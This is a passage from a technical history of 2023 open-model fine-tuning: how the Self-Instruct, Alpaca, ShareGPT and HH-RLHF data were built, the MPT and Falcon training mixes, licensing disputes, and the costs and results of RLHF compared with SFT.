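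For classification tasks, the order is reversed because GPT-3 tended to write inputs that favored one answer. When it wrote the input first for a task about spotting grammatical errors, it usually wrote a correct sentence, so nearly all the answers would have been "no error". Choosing the answer first ensures that the data includes sentences with and without errors.

In the last step, the program scores each new instruction against every instruction already in the pool using ROUGE-L, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. It keeps the instruction only if every score is below 0.7. It also rejects instructions that are too long or too short, or that mention images or graphs, which GPT-3 could not process. It removes duplicate examples and any that give different answers to the same input. None of these filters checks whether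 an answer is correct.

The process produced 52,445 instructions, about 300 per seed, and 82,439 examples. One of the researchers then checked 200 examples by hand. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of them, but the answer was correct and acceptable in only 58%, and just 54% had no fault in any part.

Even so, fine-tuning GPT-3 on the data raised its score from 6.8 to 39.9 out of 100 on 119 unfamiliar tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions. The score measured the ROUGE-L overlap between the model's answers and reference answers. An early InstructGPT model, which OpenAI had fine-tuned on human demonstrations, scored 40.8. Wang, Kordi and colleagues suggest that faulty examples still help because most have the right format or are partly right. They also report that plain GPT-3 usually wrote irrelevant, repetitive text and failed to stop when it should, which supports their explanation.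 Such text scores much lower against short references, so much of the 33-point gain could have come from learning to give a relevant answer and then stop.

### Alpaca and its descendants

For Alpaca, Taori and colleagues began with the same 175 seed tasks but replaced GPT-3 with text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that already followed instructions well. Alpaca's data is imitation data because LLaMA 7B learns from the output of a stronger model, rather than from its own output as in Self-Instruct.

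Taori and colleagues still showed the model a few tasks from the pool and asked it for more, but they simplified the rest of the procedure. They ended up with 52,002 examples and paid OpenAI less than $500, or under one cent per example. The answers average 65 tokens, about twice the length of Self-Instruct's. Alpaca's own answers were shorter than ChatGPT's, which Taori and colleagues attribute to the style of text-davinci-003.

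They also found that Alpaca made up facts more often than text-davinci-003. For instance, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, but the city has not been the capital since 1974. They did not establish whether errors like this came from the examples or from LLaMA. Much of the data was also redundant. Jha and colleagues cite a study in which about 9,000 of the examples were enough to match the performance of the full set.

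Other developers soon improved on the Alpaca data. GPT4-Alpaca keeps Alpaca's prompts but replaces the answers with GPT-4's, which are two and a half times as long. Because the prompts are identical, any difference between models trained on the two datasets must come from the answers.

Evol-Instruct, a method developed for a model called WizardLM, makes existing prompts more complex. *Rethinking Data Selection for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2024) describes how gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, rewrites Alpaca's prompts step by step. A request for a dinner recipe might become a request for a recipe that costs under ten dollars and contains no nuts. The public version has 70,000 examples, and *MUFFIN* notes that the answers are long. People don't have to write the harder tasks, but the method relies on gpt-3.5-turbo to solve them.

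Code-Alpaca applies Alpaca's method to programming. Unnatural Instructions, from late 2022, takes a similar approach to Self-Instruct but uses text-davinci-002. Its answers are the shortest in the table, at 24 tokens.

### Simulated and shared conversations

Nearly all the machine-written datasets so far consist of single questions and answers. Baize instead used conversations, which it generated by having ChatGPT write both the user's messages and the assistant's. The dataset has 210,311 examples, with an average of 3.1 exchanges each. The simulated user's messages average 18 tokens. ChatGPT's replies average only 53, far fewer than it wrote for real users. A model playing the user also has no problem to solve, so the data may lack the odd, badly explained requests that real people make.

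ShareGPT was a website where people could post their conversations with ChatGPT. Wang, Ivison and colleagues found users asking for programming help, advice on formatting a CV, pronunciation tips and fan fiction. The answers average 358 tokens, the longest of any dataset they compared.

That length matters because training usually counts only the answer tokens. Multiplying the number of examples by the average number of exchanges (3.2 for ShareGPT) and the average answer length gives about 190 million answer tokens for ShareGPT, 3.4 million for Alpaca and 3.1 million for the Flan V2 sample. If a developer simply joins the three datasets, as Wang, Ivison and colleagues did with their mixtures, ShareGPT provides well over 90% of the answer tokens.

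The size of "ShareGPT" depends on who prepared it. Vicuna's set had about 70,000 conversations. Gudibande and colleagues started with about 90,000, removed duplicates and non-English conversations, and kept about 50,000. Wang, Ivison and colleagues used a copy uploaded under a pseudonym and split long conversations into blocks of at most 2,048 tokens, which gave them 168,864 examples. So two models trained on "ShareGPT" could have learned from quite different text.

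Gudibande and colleagues combined ShareGPT conversations with about 27,000 ChatGPT answers from HC3, a dataset for comparing ChatGPT's answers with people's, and 10,000 exchanges from ChatGPT bots on Discord, a messaging service. They point out that all of this data could be collected for free, without querying OpenAI's service.

The quality of this data is hard to judge. Users chose which chats to post, so the answers are probably more impressive and amusing than ChatGPT's average. Nobody checked them for accuracy, and they include ChatGPT's mistakes and refusals. Users presumably posted their chats for others to read, and few can have expected them to become training data.

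### Turning preference data into demonstrations

Companies that wanted more data than Dolly offered, without using OpenAI's output, could use HH-RLHF, the Anthropic comparisons from which Dettmers and colleagues had kept only the preferred answers. "HH" stands for "helpful and harmless", and the conversations are between crowd workers and Anthropic's models. According to AIKosh's *Anthropic HH-RLHF*, an entry in an Indian government data catalogue, the labels record which answer is more helpful or more harmless, and the data has an MIT licence, which permits commercial use.

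MosaicML combined part of this dataset with Dolly to make dolly_hhrlhf, the training set for MPT-7B-Instruct. In the announcement, now hosted by Databricks, the team says that it liked Dolly's licence but wanted more data, and that the addition quadrupled the dataset's size. Jha and colleagues, several of whom worked at MosaicML, report that the team kept only the preferred answer from each comparison and only the first exchange from each conversation, and selected examples that were helpful and followed the user's instruction. The combined dataset has 59,300 examples, about 44,000 of them from Anthropic's data.

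Each original record had a prompt, a better answer and a worse answer. The conversion discards the worse answer, and with it the information about what made the other better. Suppose the better answer is "The capital of Tanzania is Dodoma" and the worse one is "The capital of Tanzania is Dar es Salaam". A reward model trained on the pair has to give them different scores, and only the city can account for the difference. Supervised fine-tuning uses only the better answer, which doesn't show that the city is what made it better.

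The conversion also assumes that each winning answer is good, but the original comparisons show only which answer is better. InstructGPT's formula depends only on the gap between two scores, so it gives the same result for answers scored 5 and 3 as for answers scored −3 and −5. Once the losing answers are removed, fine-tuning trains the model to imitate both winners, even though the one scored −3 was only the better of two poor answers. MosaicML's filter for helpful answers would have removed some of these cases.

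Choosing the better of two answers was still a sensible use of the data for a team without the means to train a reward model, because it produces better examples on average than picking one at random. Discarding everything after the first exchange had a more obvious drawback, because it left MPT-7B-Instruct with no examples of how to handle a follow-up question.

Anthropic's language models wrote about three quarters of the answers in dolly_hhrlhf, in conversations with crowd workers. Alpaca's answers also came from a private company's model. The main legal difference is that Anthropic published its data under a licence that allowed this use.

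### Labelling answers instead of discarding them

A research group at the University of California, Berkeley, found a way to keep the rejected answers. In April 2023 it released Koala, a chat model built on LLaMA. For datasets with human preferences, the group kept both answers and put a label in the prompt that marked the answer as good or bad. The model then trained on both with the ordinary SFT loss. For a prompt x with a better answer y₁ and a worse answer y₂, that loss is

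L = − log p_θ(y₁ | x, good) − log p_θ(y₂ | x, bad)

where "good" and "bad" stand for the text of the label. The model learns to write better answers after one label and worse answers after the other. When people use the finished model, the software always inserts the "good" label.

*A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) calls this approach preference-conditioned fine-tuning and describes several variants. One places a good and a bad answer in the same training example, each after its own label. Another replaces the labels with written scores for several qualities, and when the model is used, the prompt specifies a full score on one of them.

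The method recovers part of what MosaicML's conversion discards. Only the label in the prompt distinguishes the two answers, so the model has to learn how they differ to predict both well. The method needs no reward model or reinforcement learning, which made it affordable for a university group. But "good" still only means "better than the other one", so a poor answer is still labelled good when the other is worse. Part of the training also teaches the model to write bad answers, and a user who can edit the prompt can ask for them. Unlike RLHF, the method never scores answers the model itself produces during training, so it cannot correct faults that are absent from the dataset.

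### Terms of use, and the split between "instruct" and "chat"

OpenAI's terms banned developing competing models. This was a minor obstacle for university groups, which could release their models for research only. Koala's weights, for example, were for academic use, subject to LLaMA's licence, OpenAI's terms and ShareGPT's privacy rules. The ban was a bigger problem for companies that wanted to sell products.

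Databricks was the first to run into this problem, with the original Dolly in March 2023. Dolly used GPT-J, a 2021 base model from EleutherAI, so Meta's licence did not apply. But Databricks had fine-tuned it on Alpaca's examples, and Willison regretted that choice at the time because of the restrictions on them. Ali Ghodsi told SiliconANGLE that customers most often asked whether they could use Dolly commercially, and that the answer was "unfortunately 'no'". Databricks then held the employee contest, and released Dolly 2.0 two weeks after the original. The SiliconANGLE article also lists Alpaca, Koala, GPT4All and Vicuna as models that companies could not use because of their training data.

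MosaicML dealt with the licensing problem by releasing two assistants on the same day in May 2023. MosaicML's *MPT-7B-Instruct* (2023) describes a model for "short-form instruction following", trained on dolly_hhrlhf and available for commercial use. MPT-7B-Chat, a dialogue model, was trained on ShareGPT, HC3, Alpaca, HH-RLHF and Evol-Instruct (MosaicML, 2023), and its licence forbade commercial use. Four of those five datasets contain text from OpenAI's models. Both assistants came from the same permissively licensed base model, so the restriction on the chat version must have come from its data. Willison (2023) described the pair on the day of the release as a commercially licensed instruct model and a non-commercial chat model trained on OpenAI data.

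The labels "instruct" and "chat" describe whether a model is meant for single tasks or for conversation. In MosaicML's releases they also indicated where the data came from, because most of the available conversations with long answers came from ChatGPT. A company that avoided OpenAI's output had mostly Dolly, the academic tasks and Anthropic's comparisons, which suited a model that answers one question briefly. The main exception was OpenAssistant, which had long answers, several exchanges and a permissive licence, but it had come out only three weeks before MPT-7B.

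Developers differed on which data they considered acceptable. Falcon's developers, for example, used Baize for their instruct model. The datasets' licences gave little guidance. Liesenfeld and colleagues reported that Baize was restricted to research, but Wang, Ivison and colleagues list it under the GPL, which permits commercial use. They also list GPT4-Alpaca with a permissive licence and Alpaca with a non-commercial one, even though both consist of answers from OpenAI's models to the same prompts. A dataset's licence grants only the rights its publisher holds, so it cannot waive OpenAI's terms.

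It was also unclear whom OpenAI's terms bound. They applied to people who had accepted them to use its service, such as Alpaca's developers, but someone who downloaded ShareGPT conversations from a third party might never have agreed to them. MosaicML did not test the question and limited its chat model to non-commercial use.

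## What MPT, Falcon and the LLaMA-based models were trained on

Developers usually described their training data in a model card, a page that accompanies a model and explains how they made it and what it is for. Some cards name the datasets without giving token counts, so working out the training mix often means combining the card with an announcement, a paper and the known sizes of the datasets.

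### LLaMA-I

Meta made the first instruct model built on LLaMA, called LLaMA-I, by briefly fine-tuning the 65B model on instructions. Touvron and colleagues describe it in a short section of the LLaMA paper. They ran only one experiment because tuning was not the paper's focus. They followed the method behind Google's Flan models, which uses academic tasks rewritten as instructions, but did not report how many examples they used or how long they trained. Meta's February release contained only the base models.

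LLaMA-I answered 68.9% of MMLU's questions correctly with five solved examples in each prompt, compared with 63.4% for the base model. In earlier work listed by Touvron and colleagues, Flan tuning raised the scores of two 62B versions of Google's PaLM by 4.5 and 3.3 points. OPT, an older 30B model from Meta, gained 17 points from instruction tuning, but its base version had scored only 26.1%, barely better than guessing among four options.

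Such a short run is unlikely to have taught the model much law or chemistry. Flan's examples have short answers, and many are multiple choice, so LLaMA-I may just have become better at taking multiple-choice tests. The result also depends on the data, since tuning on seven of the eight datasets that Dettmers and colleagues tried lowered the same base model's MMLU score. Touvron and colleagues wrote that tuning also made the model better at following instructions, but they reported no measurement of that.

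### Alpaca, Vicuna and Guanaco

Taori and colleagues made Alpaca by fine-tuning LLaMA 7B on 52,002 examples, which total about 4.8 million tokens, including prompts, based on the average lengths that Wang, Ivison and colleagues measured. Taori and colleagues added safety measures to the public demo but not to the model itself. A filter based on OpenAI's moderation service screened out harmful content, and a watermark let others detect, with some probability, that Alpaca had written a text. They acknowledged that anyone with the weights could bypass both. They later took the demo down, citing hosting costs and "the inadequacies of our content filters".

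Vicuna used a larger base model, LLaMA 13B, and a single data source, ShareGPT. LMSYS kept its copy of the data private, but the copy used by Wang, Ivison and colleagues contains roughly 230 million tokens by their averages, so Vicuna probably learned from dozens of times as much text as Alpaca. Because ShareGPT was its only source, Vicuna could learn to refuse dangerous requests only from any refusals by ChatGPT in those conversations.

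Guanaco is the only one of the three whose example answers came from people. Dettmers and colleagues trained it with QLoRA on a selection of the OpenAssistant conversations. MosaicML later included that selection, which it counted as 15.6 million tokens, in one of its mixes. On the prompts LMSYS had written to test Vicuna, the best Guanaco model reached 99.3% of ChatGPT's score. Its fine-tuning data was a small fraction of the size of Vicuna's, but its base model was up to five times as large.

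### MPT-30B-Instruct

MosaicML's *MPT-30B-Instruct* (2023), the card for a model released on 22 June, gives the most complete fine-tuning recipe of the period. It lists nine datasets totaling about 43.8 million tokens.

| Dataset | What the model has to do | Tokens (millions) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answer multiple-choice questions about long articles and stories | 11.29 | 25.78% |
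| QASPER | Answer questions about research papers | 8.72 | 19.90% |
| DuoRC | Answer questions about film plots | 7.80 | 17.80% |
| dolly_hhrlhf | Follow short, general instructions | 5.89 | 13.43% |
| SummScreen | Summarise transcripts of television episodes | 4.97 | 11.33% |
| GSM8K, with reasoning | Solve school mathematics problems | 3.36 | 7.67% |
| Competition Math | Solve problems from mathematics contests | 1.60 | 3.66% |
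| DialogSum | Summarise everyday conversations | 0.10 | 0.23% |
| Spider | Turn questions into database queries | 0.089 | 0.20% |

The four sets of long documents, QuALITY, QASPER, DuoRC and SummScreen, supply about 75% of the tokens, although MosaicML describes the model as suited to "short-form instruction following". The two mathematics sets supply about 11%. The general instructions in dolly_hhrlhf, which made up all of MPT-7B-Instruct's training data, supply less than a seventh. Each dataset's share matches its size, so MosaicML seems to have pooled the datasets without weighting any of them more heavily.

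MosaicML added the extra datasets, with their long documents, to take advantage of MPT-30B's context window of 8,192 tokens, which is four times as long as LLaMA's or Falcon's. According to Databricks' release announcement, *MPT-30B*, MosaicML trained the base model on a trillion tokens in sequences of about 2,000 tokens, then on another 50 billion in sequences of about 8,000. An average example in dolly_hhrlhf has only about 99 tokens, including the prompt, so that dataset alone would have given the model no practice in following instructions about long texts.

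The table overstates how much the long documents shaped the model's writing, however. It counts every token in an example, but if the loss covers only the answers, a document in the prompt adds nothing to it. An example with a 5,000-token article and a 20-token answer has about fifty times as many tokens as an average dolly_hhrlhf example, but the model is trained to write only 20 of them. In its notes on the chat model, the team confirms that it counted prompts in the totals and that "not all 1.54B tokens are loss-generating". The card doesn't give a count of answer tokens, so the datasets' real shares of the loss are unknown, though dolly_hhrlhf's must be well above 13% because its prompts are so much shorter.

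GSM8K, one of the mathematics sets, is a common test as well as a source of training data. If MosaicML used only GSM8K's published training problems, the model was trained on the test task, but this was not contamination. Even so, a high GSM8K score would be a poor guide to how well the model handles unfamiliar kinds of problem.

Fine-tuning took 8 hours on 72 A100s. At MosaicML's price of $2.50 per GPU-hour, that comes to about $1,440. The card does not give the number of passes through the data.

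### MPT-30B-Chat

MosaicML fine-tuned the chat version from the same base model on a very different mix. This mix contained 1.54 billion tokens, about 35 times as many as the Instruct mix, and MosaicML trained on it for six epochs. The total was more than 9 billion tokens, nearly 1% as many as in MPT-30B's pretraining.

The breakdown is still available in the card of *mpt-30b-chat-q8*, a compressed copy of the model. ShareGPT supplied 821 million tokens, or 53% of the total. Camel, a collection of role-played conversations and science problems written by OpenAI's models, supplied 301 million, and a dataset listed as WizardLM supplied 297 million. The remaining 8% came from Baize, two smaller sets of GPT-4 answers (Airoboros and GPTeacher), the Guanaco selection, and "LongConversations", which MosaicML had generated with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and promised to describe later.

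Every dataset in the mix except the Guanaco selection was based on the output of OpenAI's models, and those datasets account for 99% of the tokens. MosaicML therefore called the model a research artifact and barred commercial use.

The header of the model's page, preserved in daking's *LLM-foundry update October 17, 2023 23:04:30* (2023), lists a dataset named "wizard_vicuna_70k_unfiltered" where the breakdown lists WizardLM. The name of the ShareGPT copy also contains "unfiltered". Uploaders at the time often used that word for copies from which they had removed a chatbot's refusals and moralising. A file's name is weak evidence of its contents, but if these copies fit that description, more than two thirds of the mix came from data with fewer refusals than ChatGPT had given.

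MosaicML reported that the chat model scored 37.2% on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems. Databricks reports that this beat almost every open model except WizardCoder, which is specialised in programming. MosaicML attributed the MPT-30B family's programming skill to the large amount of code in its pretraining data. The programming conversations in Camel and ShareGPT may also have raised the chat model's score, but MosaicML did not separate the two effects.

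### MPT-7B-Instruct and MPT-7B-Chat

The smaller models came out seven weeks earlier. MPT-7B-Instruct was fine-tuned only on dolly_hhrlhf, which adds Anthropic's data to Dolly. MosaicML described the addition as "quadrupling" Dolly in its May announcement, but as "doubling" it in its June one.

The combined set has about 59,300 examples, 3.95 times Dolly's 15,011, so "quadrupling" is right for the number of examples. For the amount of text, "doubling" is closer. The MPT-30B-Instruct card lists 5.89 million tokens for the combined set, about 1.9 times Dolly's estimated 3.1 million. That estimate uses the average lengths that Wang, Ivison and colleagues report. Dolly's file size gives a similar figure, since TensorFlow's catalogue lists the dataset at 12.69 MiB, or about 3.3 million tokens at four characters per token.

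The two measures differ so much because Anthropic's examples are shorter, averaging about 60 tokens for prompt and answer together, compared with about 210 for Dolly's. MosaicML did not explain why it changed the word, and it may not have had token counts in mind. Still, token count is more useful for comparing models, and by that measure MPT-7B-Instruct had slightly more training text than Alpaca.

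Copies of the base model's card, MosaicML's *MPT-7B* (2023), also differ on MPT-7B-Instruct's licence. One lists CC BY-SA 3.0 and another lists Apache 2.0, both of which allow commercial use. CC BY-SA 3.0 is probably correct, because Dolly has that licence and MosaicML also chose it for MPT-30B-Instruct.

MosaicML's *MPT-7B-Chat* (2023) gives a less complete recipe, naming the five datasets but not their sizes or proportions. It also does not explain how MosaicML selected answers from HH-RLHF. Training ran for about 8 hours on eight A100s and then for nearly 7 hours on 32 smaller A100s, which would have cost about $590 at MosaicML's prices.

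MosaicML tuned a third version, MPT-7B-StoryWriter, to read and continue whole books rather than to act as an assistant. The company continued ordinary next-token training on excerpts of fiction, each about 65,000 tokens long.

### Falcon

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) used a simpler recipe for the model that reached the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard. According to TII's *Falcon-40B-Instruct*, the institute fine-tuned Falcon-40B on 150 million tokens of Baize's simulated chats and mixed in 5% of RefinedWeb, the filtered web text that made up most of Falcon's pretraining data.

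The smaller model, *falcon-7b-instruct*, had a broader mix of 250 million tokens. TII lists 164 million from Baize (65%), 62 million from GPT4All (25%), 11 million from GPTeacher (5%) and 13 million from RefinedWeb (5%). GPT4All and GPTeacher are collections of answers from OpenAI's models. TII released both instruct models under Apache 2.0, despite the OpenAI output in their data.

TII's Baize figures for Falcon's instruct models are larger than the dataset appears to be. MosaicML counted 55 million tokens of Baize in MPT-30B-Chat's mix, and Wang, Ivison and colleagues' averages imply about 46 million. Differences between tokenizers are too small to explain the gap. TII may have counted the text once per training pass, in which case Falcon's instruct models were trained on it for about three passes. The model cards do not give the number of passes, so the token counts for Falcon and MPT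 are not directly comparable.

The cards also don't explain why the web text was included. Developers usually add pretraining data to limit forgetting, which the SFT loss alone does nothing to prevent. If 5% of the tokens come from ordinary web pages, the loss rises whenever the model gets worse at predicting such pages, and training counteracts the change. Ouyang and colleagues had used the same idea for InstructGPT, mixing pretraining text into the reinforcement learning stage because that stage had lowered the model's scores on some public tests. TII published no comparison of Falcon with and without the web text, so there is no evidence of how much it helped.

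Falcon's base models were also trained on a lot of conversation before any fine-tuning. In *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models*, Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues (2023) report that 5% of the pretraining mixture came from Reddit, Stack Overflow, Hacker News, chat logs and video subtitles. Falcon-40B was trained on a trillion tokens, so about 50 billion would have been from these sources, over 300 times the amount in Baize. Because several people can reply to one comment, Almazrouei and colleagues stored each discussion as a tree and had the model predict each reply from only the comments above it on the same branch. This gave the model practice with dialogue, but people arguing on a forum rarely behave like a patient assistant, so the model had to learn that behavior from fine-tuning.

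### What the Falcon paper added

TII promised a paper in its model cards and published it in November 2023. The paper covers pretraining in detail but leaves fine-tuning and alignment to future work. Almazrouei and colleagues describe the instruct models as "lightly tuned" versions released to demonstrate what was possible, and they add nothing to the fine-tuning details on the cards.

They report one experiment in which they fine-tuned copies of Falcon-40B on different datasets and tested each on SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks such as deciding whether one statement follows from another. Fifteen annotators also gave star ratings to answers to 250 prompts, without knowing which model had written them. The copy tuned on Flan data got the highest SuperGLUE score but the lowest ratings. Data made by the Self-Instruct method, as Alpaca's was, raised the SuperGLUE score less but greatly improved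 the ratings.

This result is also relevant to LLaMA-I, because Touvron and colleagues followed the Flan method and reported only a gain on a fixed test. It suggests that people might not have liked LLaMA-I as an assistant, although nobody tested that. The result also fits TII's decision to train its instruct models mostly on chats. The 7B model card has a note that the model "is not optimized for NLP benchmarks", just below a link to the Open LLM Leaderboard for early results. Almazrouei and colleagues do not state whether the released Falcon-40B-Instruct was one of the copies they compared, so the ratings cannot be treated as that model's score.

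The paper discusses safety more directly than the model cards. Almazrouei and colleagues strongly recommend that anyone deploying Falcon first add guardrails and test for bias and harm in the intended use. They also say that RLHF might make the models more helpful and more robust to adversarial queries (prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour). TII had released Falcon-40B-Instruct without RLHF about six months earlier.

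### What the developers did not publish

Neither MosaicML nor TII reported safety tests in the cards for these instruct models. The MPT cards warn of "lewd, biased or otherwise offensive outputs", wording that MosaicML adapted from the card for GPT-NeoX-20B, an older base model from EleutherAI. They don't report how often the models give toxic answers or refuse dangerous requests. The Falcon cards warn of stereotypes, advise users to develop guardrails, and list production use without a risk assessment as out of scope. For evaluation, they refer readers to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which did not test refusals.

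TII measured toxicity in the pretraining data. According to Almazrouei and colleagues, an automatic classifier found about as much rude or disrespectful content in RefinedWeb as in other common collections. They point out that this test does not cover social bias or harmfulness. It also cannot show how a model will respond to a harmful request.

Touvron and colleagues at Meta tested only the base LLaMA models for toxicity. They had each size continue about 100,000 prompts, and an outside service scored the continuations from 0 to 1. The 7B model averaged 0.106 and the 65B model 0.128. When the prompt asked for a polite and respectful continuation, the 7B model's average fell to 0.081, but the 65B model's rose to 0.141. Fine-tuning changes how a model responds to such requests, so these figures are of little use for predicting how Alpaca or Vicuna would behave.

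Many details of the training are also missing. Meta did not list LLaMA-I's data, and the Falcon model cards leave out the learning rate and the number of passes over the data. An outsider could nearly reproduce Alpaca or MPT-7B-Instruct, whose data is public, but could only approximate most of the others.

The table below compares the ten recipes. Token counts are for fine-tuning only and include prompts. Those marked "about" are estimates or another developer's count. None of the developers reported training a reward model or using RLHF for these models. The last column shows which mixes included preference data.

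| Model | Base model | Fine-tuning data | Tokens | Licence or terms | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-I | LLaMA 65B | Academic tasks, following Flan | Not published | Not released | None |
| Alpaca | LLaMA 7B | Answers from text-davinci-003 | About 4.8 million | Non-commercial | None |
| Vicuna | LLaMA 13B | ShareGPT | Not published | Non-commercial | None |
| Guanaco | LLaMA, up to 65B | Selected OpenAssistant conversations | About 15.6 million | Non-commercial, because of LLaMA | None |
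| MPT-7B-Instruct | MPT-7B | dolly_hhrlhf | 5.89 million | Commercial use allowed, probably CC BY-SA 3.0 | None, but SFT on preferred answers |
| MPT-7B-Chat | MPT-7B | ShareGPT, HC3, Alpaca, HH-RLHF, Evol-Instruct | Not published | CC BY-NC-SA 4.0 | None, but SFT on data from HH-RLHF |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | MPT-30B | Long documents, dolly_hhrlhf, mathematics | 43.8 million | CC BY-SA 3.0 | None, but SFT on preferred answers |
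| MPT-30B-Chat | MPT-30B | ShareGPT, Camel, WizardLM and five smaller sets | 1.54 billion, seen six times | CC BY-NC-SA 4.0 | None |
| Falcon-7B-Instruct | Falcon-7B | Baize, GPT4All, GPTeacher, 5% web text | 250 million | Apache 2.0 | None |
| Falcon-40B-Instruct | Falcon-40B | Baize, 5% web text | About 150 million | Apache 2.0 | None |

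## Why few open models used RLHF, and what Llama 2 added

None of the ten models in the table was trained with a reward model, although OpenAI's InstructGPT results had favoured RLHF over SFT alone. Stability AI wrote in 2023 that most open chatbots used instruction tuning without RLHF "because of its complexity". Developers who wanted to try RLHF needed preference data, which hardly anyone had published, and enough memory to hold several models at once. The training procedure was also easy to get wrong.

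### What RLHF needs beyond SFT

A reward model scores answers from the model being trained. As that model improves, its answers look less like those in the comparisons used to train the reward model, and the scores become unreliable. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin et al., 2023) reports that reward model accuracy can "quickly degrade" for this reason, so Meta collected comparisons of its latest model's answers before each new round of tuning.

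Meta's tests of other groups' reward models suggest how much this matters. OpenAssistant's public reward model picked the preferred answer 67.7% of the time on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, but only 53.8% on comparisons of Llama 2-Chat's answers, where guessing would get 50%. Meta's pairs were harder to judge, since many of the answers were nearly equal in quality. But that explains only part of the drop, because the accuracy of Meta's own helpfulness reward model fell less, from 72.0% to 63.2%.

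Public comparisons were plentiful. Touvron and colleagues list seven public datasets with about 1.5 million comparisons in total, more than a million of them from Stack Exchange. The developer of an open model could download all of them and still have no comparisons of its own model's answers.

Liesenfeld and colleagues called the lack of shared RLHF data a major bottleneck for smaller teams. They found that "at best half" of 15 projects shared such data, but this figure is generous because it includes instruction data such as Baize, which contains no comparisons. They acknowledged that including it "stretches the definition" of RLHF. Their separate category for RLHF weights may also overstate the use of RLHF, because a project could release tuned weights, as TII did with Falcon, without having used reinforcement learning.

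Memory was the next obstacle. PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm, works with four models:

- the model in training
- a frozen copy of the SFT model, for measuring how far the first has drifted
- the reward model, also frozen
- a value model, which learns to predict the score an answer will get

Full fine-tuning takes 12 bytes per parameter, so the two models being trained need 168 GB if each has 7 billion parameters. The two frozen models add 28 GB, and the intermediate results of the calculation take up more memory. Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023) report in *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* that running PPO on LLaMA 7B with the standard open software took eight 80 GB A100s. A machine with eight of these cost about $200,000, and they described renting one as close to impossible. Stanford had such a machine for Alpaca,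 so a well-equipped university could run PPO on a 7B model. But similar equipment was far from enough to run PPO on the 33B and 65B models that Dettmers and colleagues tuned on a single GPU.

The training loop itself is also more delicate than SFT. In each round, the model writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the program compares each score with the value model's prediction. The difference is called the advantage, A. The program then adjusts the weights to increase

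min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where ρ is the answer's probability after the adjustment divided by its probability before, and the clip function keeps ρ within ε of 1. With ε at 0.2, the value Meta used, a good answer that has become 20% more likely earns nothing extra for becoming more likely still. This keeps the steps small, but they add up over many rounds, so RLHF still needs the penalty for drifting from the SFT model.

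Generating the answers is slow too. Meta found that splitting its models across many GPUs made the other calculations efficient but slowed generation about 20-fold. It addressed this by gathering a full copy of the weights on each machine before generating. The open literature documented such details poorly. As late as October 2023, Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* set out to reproduce results from OpenAI's 2019 code and listed the details involved.

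### The early attempts

A few open groups used RLHF anyway. Stability AI presented StableVicuna as the first large-scale open source chatbot trained with it. The company fine-tuned Vicuna 13B further on OpenAssistant, GPT4All and Alpaca data, trained a reward model on about 517,000 comparisons, and then ran PPO. More than two thirds of the comparisons were votes on answers to questions in 18 subject areas, and nearly all the rest came from Anthropic's HH-RLHF. None of the comparisons involved StableVicuna's own answers. Stability AI added new SFT data along with RLHF, so comparing StableVicuna with Vicuna does not isolate the effect of either.

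OpenAssistant gives a better comparison, since Kilcher and colleagues tested both an SFT and an RLHF model built on LLaMA 33B. The RLHF model scored 89 points higher than the SFT model in a chess-style rating based on chat answers, which corresponds to winning about 63% of the time. On a set of standard language tests it scored 68.5 against 68.0, and on OpenAI's public evaluation suite the two were almost equal, at 0.51 and 0.52. The RLHF model solved 15% of HumanEval's programming problems, against the SFT model's 20%.

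Kilcher and colleagues wrote that RLHF had not brought the uniform improvement that OpenAI reported, and they suspected that their comparison data was the cause. OpenAssistant's volunteers had ranked messages written by other volunteers, because the project was already collecting those rankings for quality control, whereas OpenAI's contractors had ranked the model's own outputs. OpenAssistant's reward model therefore learned to tell good human writing from bad, but was then used to score a language model's outputs, which have different faults. Meta measured low accuracy for a public OpenAssistant reward model, which fits this explanation, though nobody retrained the chat model on better comparisons to confirm it.

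Hugging Face built StackLLaMA mainly to show that RLHF could run on modest hardware. Human feedback is "complex and expensive" to gather, as *StackLlama* explains, so the team used votes on Stack Exchange answers instead. According to Hugging Face's *Using LLaMA models with TRL*, the team first trained LLaMA on Stack Exchange text, then trained a reward model on 100,000 pairs of answers to predict which had the higher score, and then ran PPO.

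All three stages trained only LoRA adapters, and the team stored the frozen model in 8 bits for SFT and PPO. The PPO stage also didn't need a second copy of the network, because the reference model was the same frozen model without the adapters. Sun and colleagues took a similar approach a few months later and cut the hardware needed for LLaMA 7B from eight A100s to two. After ten hours of training, their model won 47.5% of comparisons with text-davinci-003, against 46.7% for a published model with full PPO training. So by the autumn of 2023, memory was a much smaller obstacle, at least for 7B models.

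### What AlpacaFarm measured

The published model came from *AlpacaFarm*, which provides the cleanest evidence of what open developers were missing. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), several of whom had worked on Alpaca, started with LLaMA 7B after SFT on 10,000 Alpaca examples. This model wrote pairs of answers to another 10,000 prompts, and crowd workers chose the better answer in each pair. Dubois and colleagues then used several methods to train the same model on these comparisons, so the methods differed almost only in how they used the data.

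They compared each result with text-davinci-003 on 805 instructions. The table gives the win rates according to crowd workers and a panel of AI judges. For the AI column, the comparisons used in training also came from AI judges.

| Method | Win rate, people | Win rate, AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on 10,000 examples (the starting point) | 44.3% | 36.7% |
| SFT on 52,000 examples | 40.7% | 39.2% |
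| Further SFT on the preferred answers | 37.9% | 36.6% |
| SFT on both answers, labelled good or bad | Not tested | 32.4% |
| Further SFT on the best of many sampled answers | 45.7% | 41.9% |
| Best of 1,024 sampled answers, with no further training | 50.7% | 45.0% |
| PPO | 55.1% | 46.8% |

PPO raised the human win rate by 10.8 points, well outside the margin of error of about 1.7 points on each figure. But SFT had already produced most of the improvement, since untuned LLaMA 7B won only 6.5% of the time. Stopping after SFT was therefore a reasonable choice for a small team on a limited budget.

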